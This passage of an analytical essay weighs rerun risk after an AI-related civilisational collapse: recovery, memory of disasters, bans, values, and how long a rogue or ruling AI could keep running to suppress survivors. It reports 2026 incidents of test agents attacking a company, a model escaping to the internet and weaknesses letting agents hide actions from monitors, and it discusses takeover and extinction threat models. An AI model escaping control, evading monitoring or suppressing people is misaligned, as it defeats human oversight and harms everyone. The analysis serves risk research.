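If p and q are both 10%, E is 0.1/0.91, or about 11%, so the possibility of reruns adds about one percentage point. If p stays at 10% but q is 50%, E is about 18%. As q approaches 100%, catastrophe becomes almost certain even if each run is fairly safe, because the runs continue until one ends that way.

Reruns can matter much more for a particular cause, such as nuclear war. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over a century at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI sets civilisation back, and a 10% existential risk on the rerun. That adds 0.5 percentage points, for a total of about 0.6%, six times Ord's figure. Preventing a first catastrophe is still usually the better use of effort. When p and q are both 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces E ten times as much as lowering q by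 one point.

Estimating q is hard. One objection is that a superintelligence that shared human goals would prevent pandemics and wars, leaving almost no chance of a setback. MacAskill replies that several rival powers might control such systems and coordinate poorly, and that AI could make biological weapons cheaper while improving defences against them. One reader of the draft still thought 10% was too high, because pandemics cannot kill robots. Robots need mines and energy but not farms, and a small number of AI systems could keep the practical expertise of almost every field.

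MacAskill also thinks that fewer independent powers would mean a lower q, which he sees as a modest argument for a world led by one trusted coalition. Another reader worried that trying to create such a world could cause the setback. Leaders with nuclear weapons might attack before a rival secured permanent control, even if they expected the rival to rule kindly.

The draft also defines the first run incorrectly, which affects the formula. It says the run lasts until humanity is robustly secure, with good global governance, but setbacks after that point would be unlikely. When a reader raised this, MacAskill agreed that the run should end earlier, once people have solved alignment even for superintelligence. He said that concepts often shift in this way in AI-written text and that he had missed this case. Under the corrected definition, q covers everything that could go wrong between solving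 alignment and reaching lasting security, a period that might last many decades.

The formula also assumes that lasting security is attainable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions the assumption that existential risk is high now but will soon become very low. If a "safe" civilisation still had a 1% risk of existential catastrophe each century, it would have a 63% chance of suffering one within 10,000 years. An extra percentage point of risk from reruns would make little difference to that.

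### When AI causes the collapse

MacAskill's formula needs a small change for a collapse that AI itself causes, such as a defeated takeover that ruins industry. This version is an adaptation made here, and MacAskill does not give it. Let a be the chance that a run ends in permanent failure, such as extinction or endless AI rule. Let c be the chance that it ends in a collapse from which people recover. Otherwise the run ends in lasting safety. With identical reruns,

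E = a + c × E

and therefore

E = a / (1 − c)

With the invented values a = 8% and c = 4%, E is 0.08/0.96, or about 8.3%. The rerun adds only a third of a percentage point, because the collapse is unlikely and most reruns succeed. The algebra is the same as MacAskill's, with a in place of p and c in place of (1 − p) × q, but c is now the chance that people fail with AI and get another try, rather than the chance that they succeed and then have bad luck.

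Identical reruns are a strong assumption in that case, because they require every collapse counted in c to be followed by recovery and a new attempt. If 5% of those collapses were permanent, which matches the lower end of MacAskill's confidence in recovery, E would rise to about 8.5%.

They also require second-run risk to equal first-run risk. To drop that requirement, let r be the total chance that people who have been through the collapse end in permanent failure. Then

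E = a + c × r

With a and c as before, E is 8% if r is zero, 10% if r is 50% and 12% if r is 100%. Even a second attempt that was certain to fail would add only four percentage points, because the chance of needing one is only 4%. That is reassuring only before a collapse, since people living after one would face r itself.

MacAskill expects a rebuilt civilisation to face more danger in developing AI than the first one did. He thinks today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar, so a rebuilt civilisation would probably do worse. If first-run risk were 5%, second-run risk 20% and the chance of a setback 10%, the possibility of a setback would add about two percentage points of risk, 40% as much as the first run. Rebuilt governments might also be worse, and survivors might inherit dangerous technology without the habits that made it safer. Other writers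 expect the memory of a disaster to lower second-run risk.

Runs can also differ in how much they deplete materials, as in Arepo's decay model. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* adds that a civilisation with a long industrial era would use up more materials than one that collapsed early, but might leave behind more knowledge and more durable machines. Two collapses could therefore be identical in the formula but leave very different chances of getting AI right.

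Finally, MacAskill's formula implicitly assumes that the risk is the same on each run, whatever happened on earlier ones. But much of the risk from AI may reflect ignorance about how hard alignment is. If alignment is very hard, it will be hard on every run, and a collapse caused by AI would be evidence that it is. The 8% that seemed right before the collapse would then be too low for the people who had to try again.

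## The case that a second attempt would be safer

MacAskill's draft gives reasons why a second attempt at building AI might be safer than the first, although he expects it to be riskier. The catastrophe could act as a warning, survivors could build more cautious institutions, and some knowledge of what went wrong might remain. People might even ban advanced AI altogether.

### What survivors would know and could change

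In a comment on the draft, Matt Putz predicted that a rebuilt society would spend heavily on studying the one before it. Historians would want to understand a civilisation more advanced than their own, and investors would have an even stronger motive, because good records of the old world would show them in advance which technologies would matter. Many of today's richest people made their money by realising early that the internet, software or AI would be important. Putz thought it would be obvious very early on that the old civilisation had reached something like human-level AI. He expected this to transform the politics of AI and plausibly make the problem easier the second time.

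People who warn about AI today are describing a disaster that nobody has seen, so a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence. In a rebuilt world the evidence would be everywhere, provided that people correctly blamed AI. They probably would after a defeated takeover, but perhaps not after an engineered plague. Ruins could also lead people to redevelop technology as much as deter them, because a wrecked aircraft shows that flight is possible but not why the flights stopped. One reader commenting on MichaelA's *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (2020), a forum post about a talk by the researcher Karim Jebari, argued that survivors would recover faster because they would know that billions of people had once had flying machines and instant communication.

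Putz saw that the same knowledge could speed up a race. Scientists and investors would know which research had paid off, so money might flow into AI much earlier. He thought faster growth could help, because people who are getting richer have less reason to fight over what there is, but that it could also do harm, because AI progress is already alarmingly fast. Researchers proposed artificial neural networks in the 1940s, and most of the field neglected them for long stretches before 2012, but people who knew that neural networks would work would not wait so long.

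Old records could also narrow the gaps between competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. In a rebuilt world, every competitor with access to the records could follow the old civilisation in the same way. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team has room to be careful only if its lead is large, so a world of close competitors would be dangerous.

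Another of MacAskill's readers thought survivors might do better because they could see how earlier institutions had failed and would be free of the incentives that keep existing ones in place. Those incentives are now very large. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, and its new shareholders presumably want a return. A collapse would wipe out their holdings, and survivors could write rules for AI before an AI industry existed to oppose them. But they would have little reason to do so while short of food and centuries away from a chip factory, and once AI was within reach, people could again profit from it.

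### How long people remember disasters

Flood records can be used to measure how long a disaster affects what people do, as opposed to what they can recall. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 towns and villages founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries. For seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845, they measured how high above the nearest river or stream people built new settlements in the 25 years before each flood and in the generations after it.

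For about 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements on higher ground. In the second generation, the average height of new settlements fell back to roughly what it had been before the flood, and the third and fourth generations showed no further trend. Fanta and colleagues conclude that flood memory depends on living witnesses, and that a warning has to be repeated roughly once a generation to stay effective. They also argue that written chronicles did not change how ordinary communities behaved.

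Some of their results fit this account less well. The rise after floods was larger in the rest of the country than in the Vltava region, although they point out that many of the floods struck much of Central Europe. Within the Vltava region, settlements founded after floods stood on higher and higher ground as the centuries passed, which might mean that some memory did last, or that later settlers were moving into hillier country. People may also have remembered the danger but decided that daily access to water was worth a flood every few generations. This last explanation is no more comforting than forgetting in the case of AI, which would also offer daily benefits at the risk of a rare disaster.

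The Czech University of Life Sciences Prague notes that The Economist compared its three researchers' findings with the history of New Orleans. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, Louisiana's governor vowed that nothing like it would happen again, but 40 years later Hurricane Katrina devastated the city. People had not simply forgotten Betsy, because Congress authorised new flood defences after it. Engineers had still not finished them when Katrina arrived, which shows that a warning can be strong enough to start a precaution without being strong enough to get it completed.

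Even at 1% growth a year, eight million survivors would need around 460 years, or about 18 generations of 25 years, to reach 800 million, the world's population when Britain began to industrialise. If fear of AI faded as quickly as fear of floods did in the flood study, it would stop affecting decisions long before anyone could build AI again. But it could last much longer, since a collapse would be a far greater shock than a flood and its ruins would stay in view. Survivors might also build the warning into religion or law, which the flood study did not examine.

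Memory would be a much better safeguard after a short setback than after a long one. One of MacAskill's readers argued that losing even ten years of progress could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that such setbacks are more likely than losses of a century. After a ten-year setback, the people who rebuilt AI would have lived through the disaster, but many of the old governments, companies and rivalries would also still be there. A longer setback would be more likely to remove those interests, but people would also be more likely to forget the danger.

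MacAskill himself doubts that memory of a catastrophe would help. He does not think the 1918 influenza left people better prepared for Covid-19, let alone that the sixth-century Plague of Justinian did. Another commenter disagreed, betting that earlier pandemics had improved the response to Covid-19 and citing the speed of vaccine development.

Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines quickly partly because they had already been working on two other coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, which appeared in 2002 and 2012. This suggests that recent scares matter more than a disaster a century old, such as the 1918 flu pandemic. However, American planners studied how cities had coped in 1918 when they wrote pandemic guidance in 2007, after almost every witness had died. Specialists can still learn from records after the public has stopped worrying. To benefit from the first disaster, a rebuilt civilisation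 would need such specialists and a government that listened to them.

### Past attempts to hold back a technology

Survivors who remembered the catastrophe would still have to restrain themselves. Reproductive cloning is an example of restraint that has held so far. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning a person, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. The temptation is weak, though, because few people want a clone, most attempts in animals fail, and a country that cloned people would gain no power over its neighbours.

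Poison gas is a better comparison for AI, because it seemed to offer an advantage in war. In 1899, at a conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres, from cylinders instead of shells, and within five months Britain was using chlorine too. The ban failed once one side thought gas might break a deadlock.

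The history after the First World War is more favourable to the optimists. Governments banned gas again in 1925, and in the Second World War the European armies did not use it against each other on the battlefield, although both sides had large stocks. Many of their leaders had served in the trenches. Fear of retaliation mattered too, since Italy and Japan used gas in the 1930s against opponents who could not reply in kind. This looks like a society learning from a disaster within one generation, though the restraint held best between countries that could retaliate against each other.

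AI might be easier to renounce than poison gas in one way, because a misaligned system would threaten the country that built it. But that helps only if leaders believe it. A country that kept AI out of its own territory might also still have to deal with countries that had it. Japan's rulers faced a similar problem when foreign warships arrived.

### The response to the incidents of 2026

AI companies and governments have recently had some smaller warnings of their own. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 19 August the leading companies had slowed down enough that *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Unlike racing drivers, Siegler added,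 the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely used software* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October, less than a month after stopping. Three weeks later METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

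Governments responded mainly by making agreements with the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six firms signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

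The companies added deadlines to the accord on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

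Anthropic went further than the accord required. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company had wanted stronger safeguards first. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued.

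Amodei also argued that voluntary measures are not enough and proposed five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. A regulator could block dangerous releases after outside testing, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) describes the other two principles as a speed limit, to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and a slower pace of development generally. Hours after Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

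The incidents had led to real pauses by early December, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. Amodei still calls pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He would stop AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiation, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

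ChinaTalk is more hopeful about restraint by one country. If Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States might be able to regulate without a treaty. That could give more time, though perhaps fewer years than Lifland wants.

These incidents were tiny compared with a collapse, and survivors would have far stronger reasons for caution than anyone had in 2026. But if a rebuilt world had rival powers, each could still make the main argument against stopping, that it must not let the other build AI first, and the memory of a catastrophe would not make that argument false.

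### Whether people's values would be better or worse

How rivals treated each other would depend partly on their values, which might not return along with their technology. Readers of the forum post *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* imagine 100 recovered worlds and guess in how many of them people hold worse, similar or better values than before the collapse. MacAskill leans towards worse because of regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an unusual one. If today's world is unusually liberal and democratic, a recovered world would probably be less so.

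He adds that an authoritarian world might be better at preventing catastrophes, so the societies that suffer them would tend to be the liberal ones, which have more to lose. But he says that people have challenged him on this, that he does not find his case very strong, and that someone might be biased towards it for obvious reasons.

In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) replies to MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who both expected a catastrophe to set democracy back. OscarD considers a nuclear war that leaves fewer than a billion people alive. The places most likely to keep growing food include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. OscarD relied partly on language models for this list, but it matches Rodriguez's account of nuclear winter. A pandemic or an AI takeover might spare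 very different places.

To judge how rare democracy is, OscarD had an AI model list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each was and how much it had inherited the idea from others. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD only quickly checked the borderline cases and calls the evidence weak, but infers that at least one of a few dozen independent societies would probably develop some democratic features.

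The arithmetic supports that modest conclusion. If each society had a 4 in 74 chance, the probability that at least one of 36 became democratic would be

1 − (70/74)^36 ≈ 86%

However, the expected number of democracies is only about two. If all 36 were equally likely to industrialise first, the chance that a democracy did so would be about one in 18. Each democracy would have to be 17 times as likely as each of the others to make the odds even. The rate may be too low, because some of the 74 had inherited democracy and could not count as new origins. Memory could also help in Australia, where OscarD expects people to remember democracy and want it back if recovery took tens or hundreds of years, though perhaps not thousands.

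Some evidence suggests that democracies would have an advantage. OscarD argues that inclusive political institutions support long-run growth, so the societies that eventually dominated would probably have them. Existential Crunch's *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on collapse, adds that more participatory societies tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. But the reader who stressed that survivors would know what was possible also worried that this knowledge could favour central control. Markets are good at exploring when nobody knows what will work, but a dictatorship may be better at repeating what others have already done. That reader still expected markets and some form of democracy to return. MichaelA was less confident, because democracies might do badly in a world where most countries had modern industry and authoritarian governments.

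Moral attitudes are even harder to predict. MacAskill expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded. OscarD thinks ruthless people might do best at first, by looting, but that cooperative communities would outlast them within years. OscarD also expects values such as the rejection of slavery to pass at least partly from the old world to the new. OscarD and MacAskill agree that a disaster would probably have little effect on how wise people are about technology, and OscarD adds that states could become more suspicious of each other. In the racing model, more suspicion means higher enmity, which reduces safety.

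David Denkenberger commented beneath the study that even if good values eventually returned, a period of worse ones could shape the goals people gave to an advanced AI, which might then preserve those goals permanently. He also thought a damaged world might be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian government. A society returning to democracy could therefore lose its chance if it rebuilt chip factories a century too early.

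### A lasting ban on AI

A ban on AI would give people time to rebuild their institutions before they had to deal with it. A rebuilt civilisation would be in a good position to enforce a ban at first, because it would have few chip factories to inspect. Keeping the ban would be harder. If it had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. At 0.1% a year, it would have about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years. The yearly risk would probably rise as computers improved and people forgot the reason for the ban, unless schools and courts preserved the memory of it.

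A lasting ban could also do harm. In MacAskill's slow route to a setback, a frightened public bans advanced AI while birth rates fall, and by 2400 a few hundred million people live in low-tech societies. Their numbers eventually recover, and their descendants have to face AI again, centuries after the original fright.

The dates are plausible if birth rates stay low. Keeping the population steady takes about 2.1 children per woman. At an average of 1.6, each generation would be about 24% smaller than the last, and eight billion people would become 300 million after 12 generations, or roughly 360 years. One of MacAskill's readers doubted that the decline could last that long, because groups that have more children would replace those that have fewer. If just 1% of today's population grew by 1% a year, they would number nearly three billion after 360 years. The decline would continue only if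 their children kept joining the low-birth-rate majority or adopting its habits.

A ban on AI would remove one way of coping with falling birth rates, since robots and AI systems could do skilled work for which there were too few people. A shrinking society without them would have to train enough people to run every essential industry, or give some industries up. A narrower ban, on only the most powerful systems, would let people keep simpler robots and software, but it would be harder to enforce because the factories that made chips for the robots could also make them for a forbidden AI.

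## How long an AI could keep running after the economy collapses

An AI with reasons to stop survivors from rebuilding could do so only while it was running. At present, it would depend on people to operate power stations, make chips and replace broken parts. If the catastrophe killed those people or made them leave their jobs to look for food, the AI would lose that support at about the same time as everybody else.

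RAND researchers came across this problem when they studied whether an AI could kill everyone. Their report is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in *Scientific American* ("Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?"). The team left aside whether an AI would try. Their hypothesis was that no scenario is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and they looked for ways to disprove it. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill everyone, but only if the AI also reached the communities that had isolated themselves.

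They concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that could cause it, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people. It would need the last because there would still be people to kill after society collapsed. An AI that wanted to stop survivors from rebuilding would have to last even longer than one bent on extinction, which could stop once the final person died. The AI preventing rebuilding would have to last for as long as anybody might rebuild, and the shortest wait in Rodriguez's best guess was a century.

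*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an online reply, objects that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That is true only if the AI can maintain its own machines.

### Electricity and cooling

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment. Automatic equipment corrects small mismatches and disconnects lines and power stations when a mismatch is large enough to damage them. People deal with everything else. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees while a software fault silenced a control room's alarms, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. If nobody trimmed the trees or watched the screens, a similar failure would probably happen within days or weeks, and nobody would restart the grid. This estimate is a judgement,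 since no country has left its grid unattended.

Without workers to move fuel and clear ash, a coal plant would probably stop within days. A gas plant could run until the pipeline lost pressure. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for 18 to 24 months but shuts down automatically if it loses its connection to the grid. Hydroelectric stations are the best prospect, because operators already run many of them remotely. One might keep going for months or years, until debris blocked the intake or a bearing wore out. But an AI could use that power only while the line to the data centre stayed up.

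Data centres have diesel generators, usually with fuel for a day or two. They also need cooling, and chips slow down or switch off within minutes if the pumps or fans stop.

Whether an AI could run on solar panels instead of the grid would depend on how much computing it needed. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Panels average about a fifth of their rated output over a year, so running those chips would take about 1.75 million 400-watt panels, plus batteries for the night. A single server with eight chips, which can run many of today's large models, needs about 11 kilowatts, or 140 panels, roughly as many as fit on the roofs of ten houses.

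A small AI could run for years without a grid. A large one would have to keep control of a dam or a solar farm and be able to repair it.

### How quickly AI chips fail

AI Impacts puts the working life of a graphics processor at about five to seven years. Suppose instead, more generously, that 9% of an AI's chips fail for good each year and that it cannot replace them. If it starts with 100,000, the number left after t years is

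100,000 × 0.91^t

which gives about 39,000 after ten years. The 9% is an assumption, and rates from real clusters can be much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

| Years without replacements | 9% a year | 2% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91,000 | 78,000 | 54,000 |
| 5 | 62,000 | 30,000 | 4,600 |
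| 10 | 39,000 | 8,900 | 200 |
| 25 | 9,500 | 230 | 0 |

The monthly columns are too pessimistic because they treat every failure as permanent. Errors are more common than permanent failures, and technicians can often fix a fault by restarting a machine or swapping a cheap part. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer, and estimated that a larger system would need 5–20% more machines than its work required to cover failures. That margin is manageable, but the estimate assumes that somebody is repairing the failed machines.

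Newer chips can be less reliable than older ones. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the H100 suffers memory errors about 3.2 times as often as the older A100. Network equipment is more reliable. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, so about 7% would fail in ten years at that rate.

Hardware failures disrupt training much more than they disrupt running a finished model. When Meta trained a language model called OPT-175B, all 992 chips worked on one job, so a single failure could stop the whole run. Meta had to restart it more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. If copies of a finished model run on separate servers, one server can break without stopping the others. An AI with ageing hardware could therefore keep running for a long time but would find it hard to train a better successor. The expectation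 that a victorious AI would improve itself while survivors struggled depends on a working supply of chips.

An AI could make its supply of chips last longer by keeping most of them switched off. If it ran 10,000 chips and stored 90,000, it would use up about 900 spares a year at the 9% rate, so the spares would last a century if they did not deteriorate. In practice capacitors age and contacts corrode, so the spares would run out sooner. The AI could also send robots to collect chips from other data centres, taking hardware that survivors might later want.

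Making new chips would be much harder. AI Impacts notes that each step in the supply chain has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, also describes chip factories as the main difficulty, but suggests that robots building robots might set up the whole industrial base in about a year. It also says that this base would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which makes a year look very fast.

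An AI that didn't need to make chips at a profit could use simpler equipment. Electron-beam machines, which draw a chip's pattern directly with a beam of electrons, are much simpler than the best optical ones but far too slow for commercial production. An AI with decades to work could build a great many of them. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and machine parts, and robots able to handle them.

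### What robots can repair in 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, it would need robots to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips. To keep growing, it would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, build data centres and prepare for rare events such as geomagnetic storms. She says AI systems clearly are not self-sufficient today, but thinks it more likely than not that they could be within ten years, and possible within five.

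In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI could do without humans. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives a less than 10% chance that this happens within 20 years, a middle estimate of 50 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Delivery robots and driverless cars have spread much more slowly than he expected after the technology seemed to work.

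Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots that can walk, dance and pick things up. Lee thinks they are still far from matching human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He also stresses that a prototype might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Cotra thinks the robots' main limitation is their control software, so a more capable AI might do much more with existing robots.

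How long a suppressor could keep running depends partly on which jobs robots could do. Present machines can clean solar panels, inspect power lines from the air and carry parts across a flat floor. With some preparation they could probably swap a failed server for a spare. They are much less likely to be able to splice a cable in a flooded trench, rebuild a large transformer or replace a turbine bearing. Lee adds that companies usually find it cheaper to buy a specialised machine that does most of a job and pay a person to do the rest. A collapse that removed those workers would leave the machines able to do only part of each job.

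Unreliable robots might still be enough for a small site. If each one broke down after a week's work and another took a day to fix it, about a quarter of the fleet would be either broken or doing repairs at any time. An AI could tolerate that at a small site while the spare parts lasted, but not across a world economy, which is why Lee thinks reliability matters more as the number of robots grows.

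### Whether human workers could fill the gap

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Many of these people do jobs that must be done on site, such as working in a mine in Chile or climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cable. Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which an AI makes the decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces, so the workers need little training. Lee expects this to be possible at least a decade before robots can replace people. But he doubts that anyone would put up with it, and thinks it would take tens of millions of workers.

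AI Impacts makes the related objection that an AI might persuade or coerce a few chosen people, but it would be much harder to do the same to everyone with the relevant skills, who are spread across many countries.

Keeping one site running, with a dam, a data centre and the line between them, might take a thousand workers or fewer. In Britain after the agricultural revolution, each farm worker fed six people, including himself. At that rate, if half of a community works, a thousand technicians need a community of about 3,000. An AI could offer such a community electric light, medical advice and protection, and some people would probably accept.

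A workforce of 3,000 people could keep old machines going for decades, but it could not make advanced chips, so the AI's computing power would still shrink. The workers could also cut off the AI's electricity whenever they were willing to lose their own. Making advanced chips would take a much larger workforce to run mines, smelters and chip factories, which would amount to a rebuilt industrial society under the AI's control.

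### Remedies that would cause a collapse

A rogue AI would need power and communications, so people could fight it by cutting these off, although the drastic methods would wreck much of what they were defending. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three actions that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and found none of them reliable.

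One way to stop the AI would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where their electromagnetic pulse would burn out electronics. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field tenfold, so data centres might survive an attack that wrecked the power grid. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer points out that if the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack would cripple people and leave the AI able to continue.

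Another option is to shut down the internet. To disable its main routing system, large network companies, many of them outside the United States, would all have to withdraw their routes at once. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is easier to attack, because American organisations operate nine of its 12 groups of root servers. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables would take even longer, because defenders would have to disconnect more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of essential industries, which could start the collapse that the defenders were trying to prevent.

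Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools look somewhat more promising, but they are speculative. A program might spread through infected computers and use up their processing power, or hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. A hunting program with enough freedom to succeed might also escape control. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal it from many scattered machines.

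Vermeer thinks that if people know which buildings the AI is using, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. It would also do much less harm after a collapse. Switching off a region's electricity today endangers hospitals and water supplies, but survivors whose grid had already failed would lose almost nothing by cutting the line from a dam to a data centre, if they could get near it.

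### Watching the planet or holding a few sites

To enforce a limit on human technology everywhere, an AI would have to see what people were building and be able to destroy it. It could watch by satellite, but many satellites in low orbits last only about five years before they run out of propellant and fall. Some last much longer. Landsat 5, an American satellite built to last three years, took pictures for almost 29, although engineers on the ground kept it working. To replace failed satellites, the AI would need rockets. It would also need aircraft, missiles or machines on the ground in every inhabited region, and fuel for them. An AI with all this could prevent survivors from keeping anything visible from above, including power stations, large smelters and railways.

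The AI would also have trouble keeping in touch with distant sites. Undersea cables have roughly 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly caused by fishing gear and ships' anchors. The cables would last longer with fewer ships at sea, but earthquakes and wear would still break them, and no ships would come to repair them.

An AI limited to a few sites could do much less. Ten sites with drones that could strike up to 100 kilometres away would cover about 314,000 square kilometres, or 0.2% of the world's land. People elsewhere could farm, mine and build steam engines without interference. The AI could still keep survivors out of the places it held, which would matter if those were the surviving dams or chip factories.

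An AI confined to surviving computers might be able to keep people from restoring computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found that AI models are getting better at the skills they would need to copy themselves onto other computers, so survivors who reconnected old machines could give a hidden AI more places to run. They could avoid this by building power stations with no computers in them, as engineers did until the middle of the twentieth century. A confined AI would therefore hinder a return to today's technology much more than a return to that of 1930.

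### How long suppression could last

Nobody has tested these limits on a real system, so the durations below are rough inferences from how long power supplies, chips and robots last.

| Situation | What keeps the AI running | How long it could suppress rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Defeated takeover with hidden copies | Leftover chips, with a few solar panels or a dam | Days or weeks for copies that need the grid; perhaps 10 to 20 years around a few supplied sites |
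| (b) Disaster caused by people | No AI is trying to suppress anyone | Not at all, though stray weapons or malware might be dangerous for a time |
| (c) Ruling AI that still needs people | Captured industry and human workers | Years without the workers; decades with them |
| (c) Ruling AI that is self-sufficient | Its own robots, mines and factories | No limit from hardware |
| (d) Ruling AI that breaks down | Automatic machines with nobody in charge | Days to a few years after the failure |

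A copy of a model on a disk cannot do anything until somebody runs it. But after a defeated takeover (a), survivors who could not rule out hidden copies might be afraid to turn their networks back on for decades after the last active copy had stopped.

Under a ruling AI (c), the outcome depends largely on whether the AI becomes self-sufficient before its inherited machines wear out. If it lost 9% of its chips each year, half would be gone in a little over seven years. Cotra's ten-year forecast and Lee's fifty-year one are both for a working economy, in which companies pay engineers to automate factories. An AI that had wrecked that economy would probably take longer to become self-sufficient, unless it was already close. Suppression would therefore probably either fail within a few decades or continue indefinitely. A patient AI would have good reason to keep the economy running until it no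 longer needed people, and a takeover that began with a collapse would be more likely to come from an AI that was hurried, mistaken or losing.

A breakdown (d) would end deliberate suppression, but some of the damage could continue. Vermeer's team found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet too hot to live on, and that these gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A smaller release might leave people alive but prevent most farming. The AI would have to run its chemical plants only long enough to make the gas, and the release could hold back rebuilding for centuries after the AI stopped running.

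## How much practical knowledge would survive

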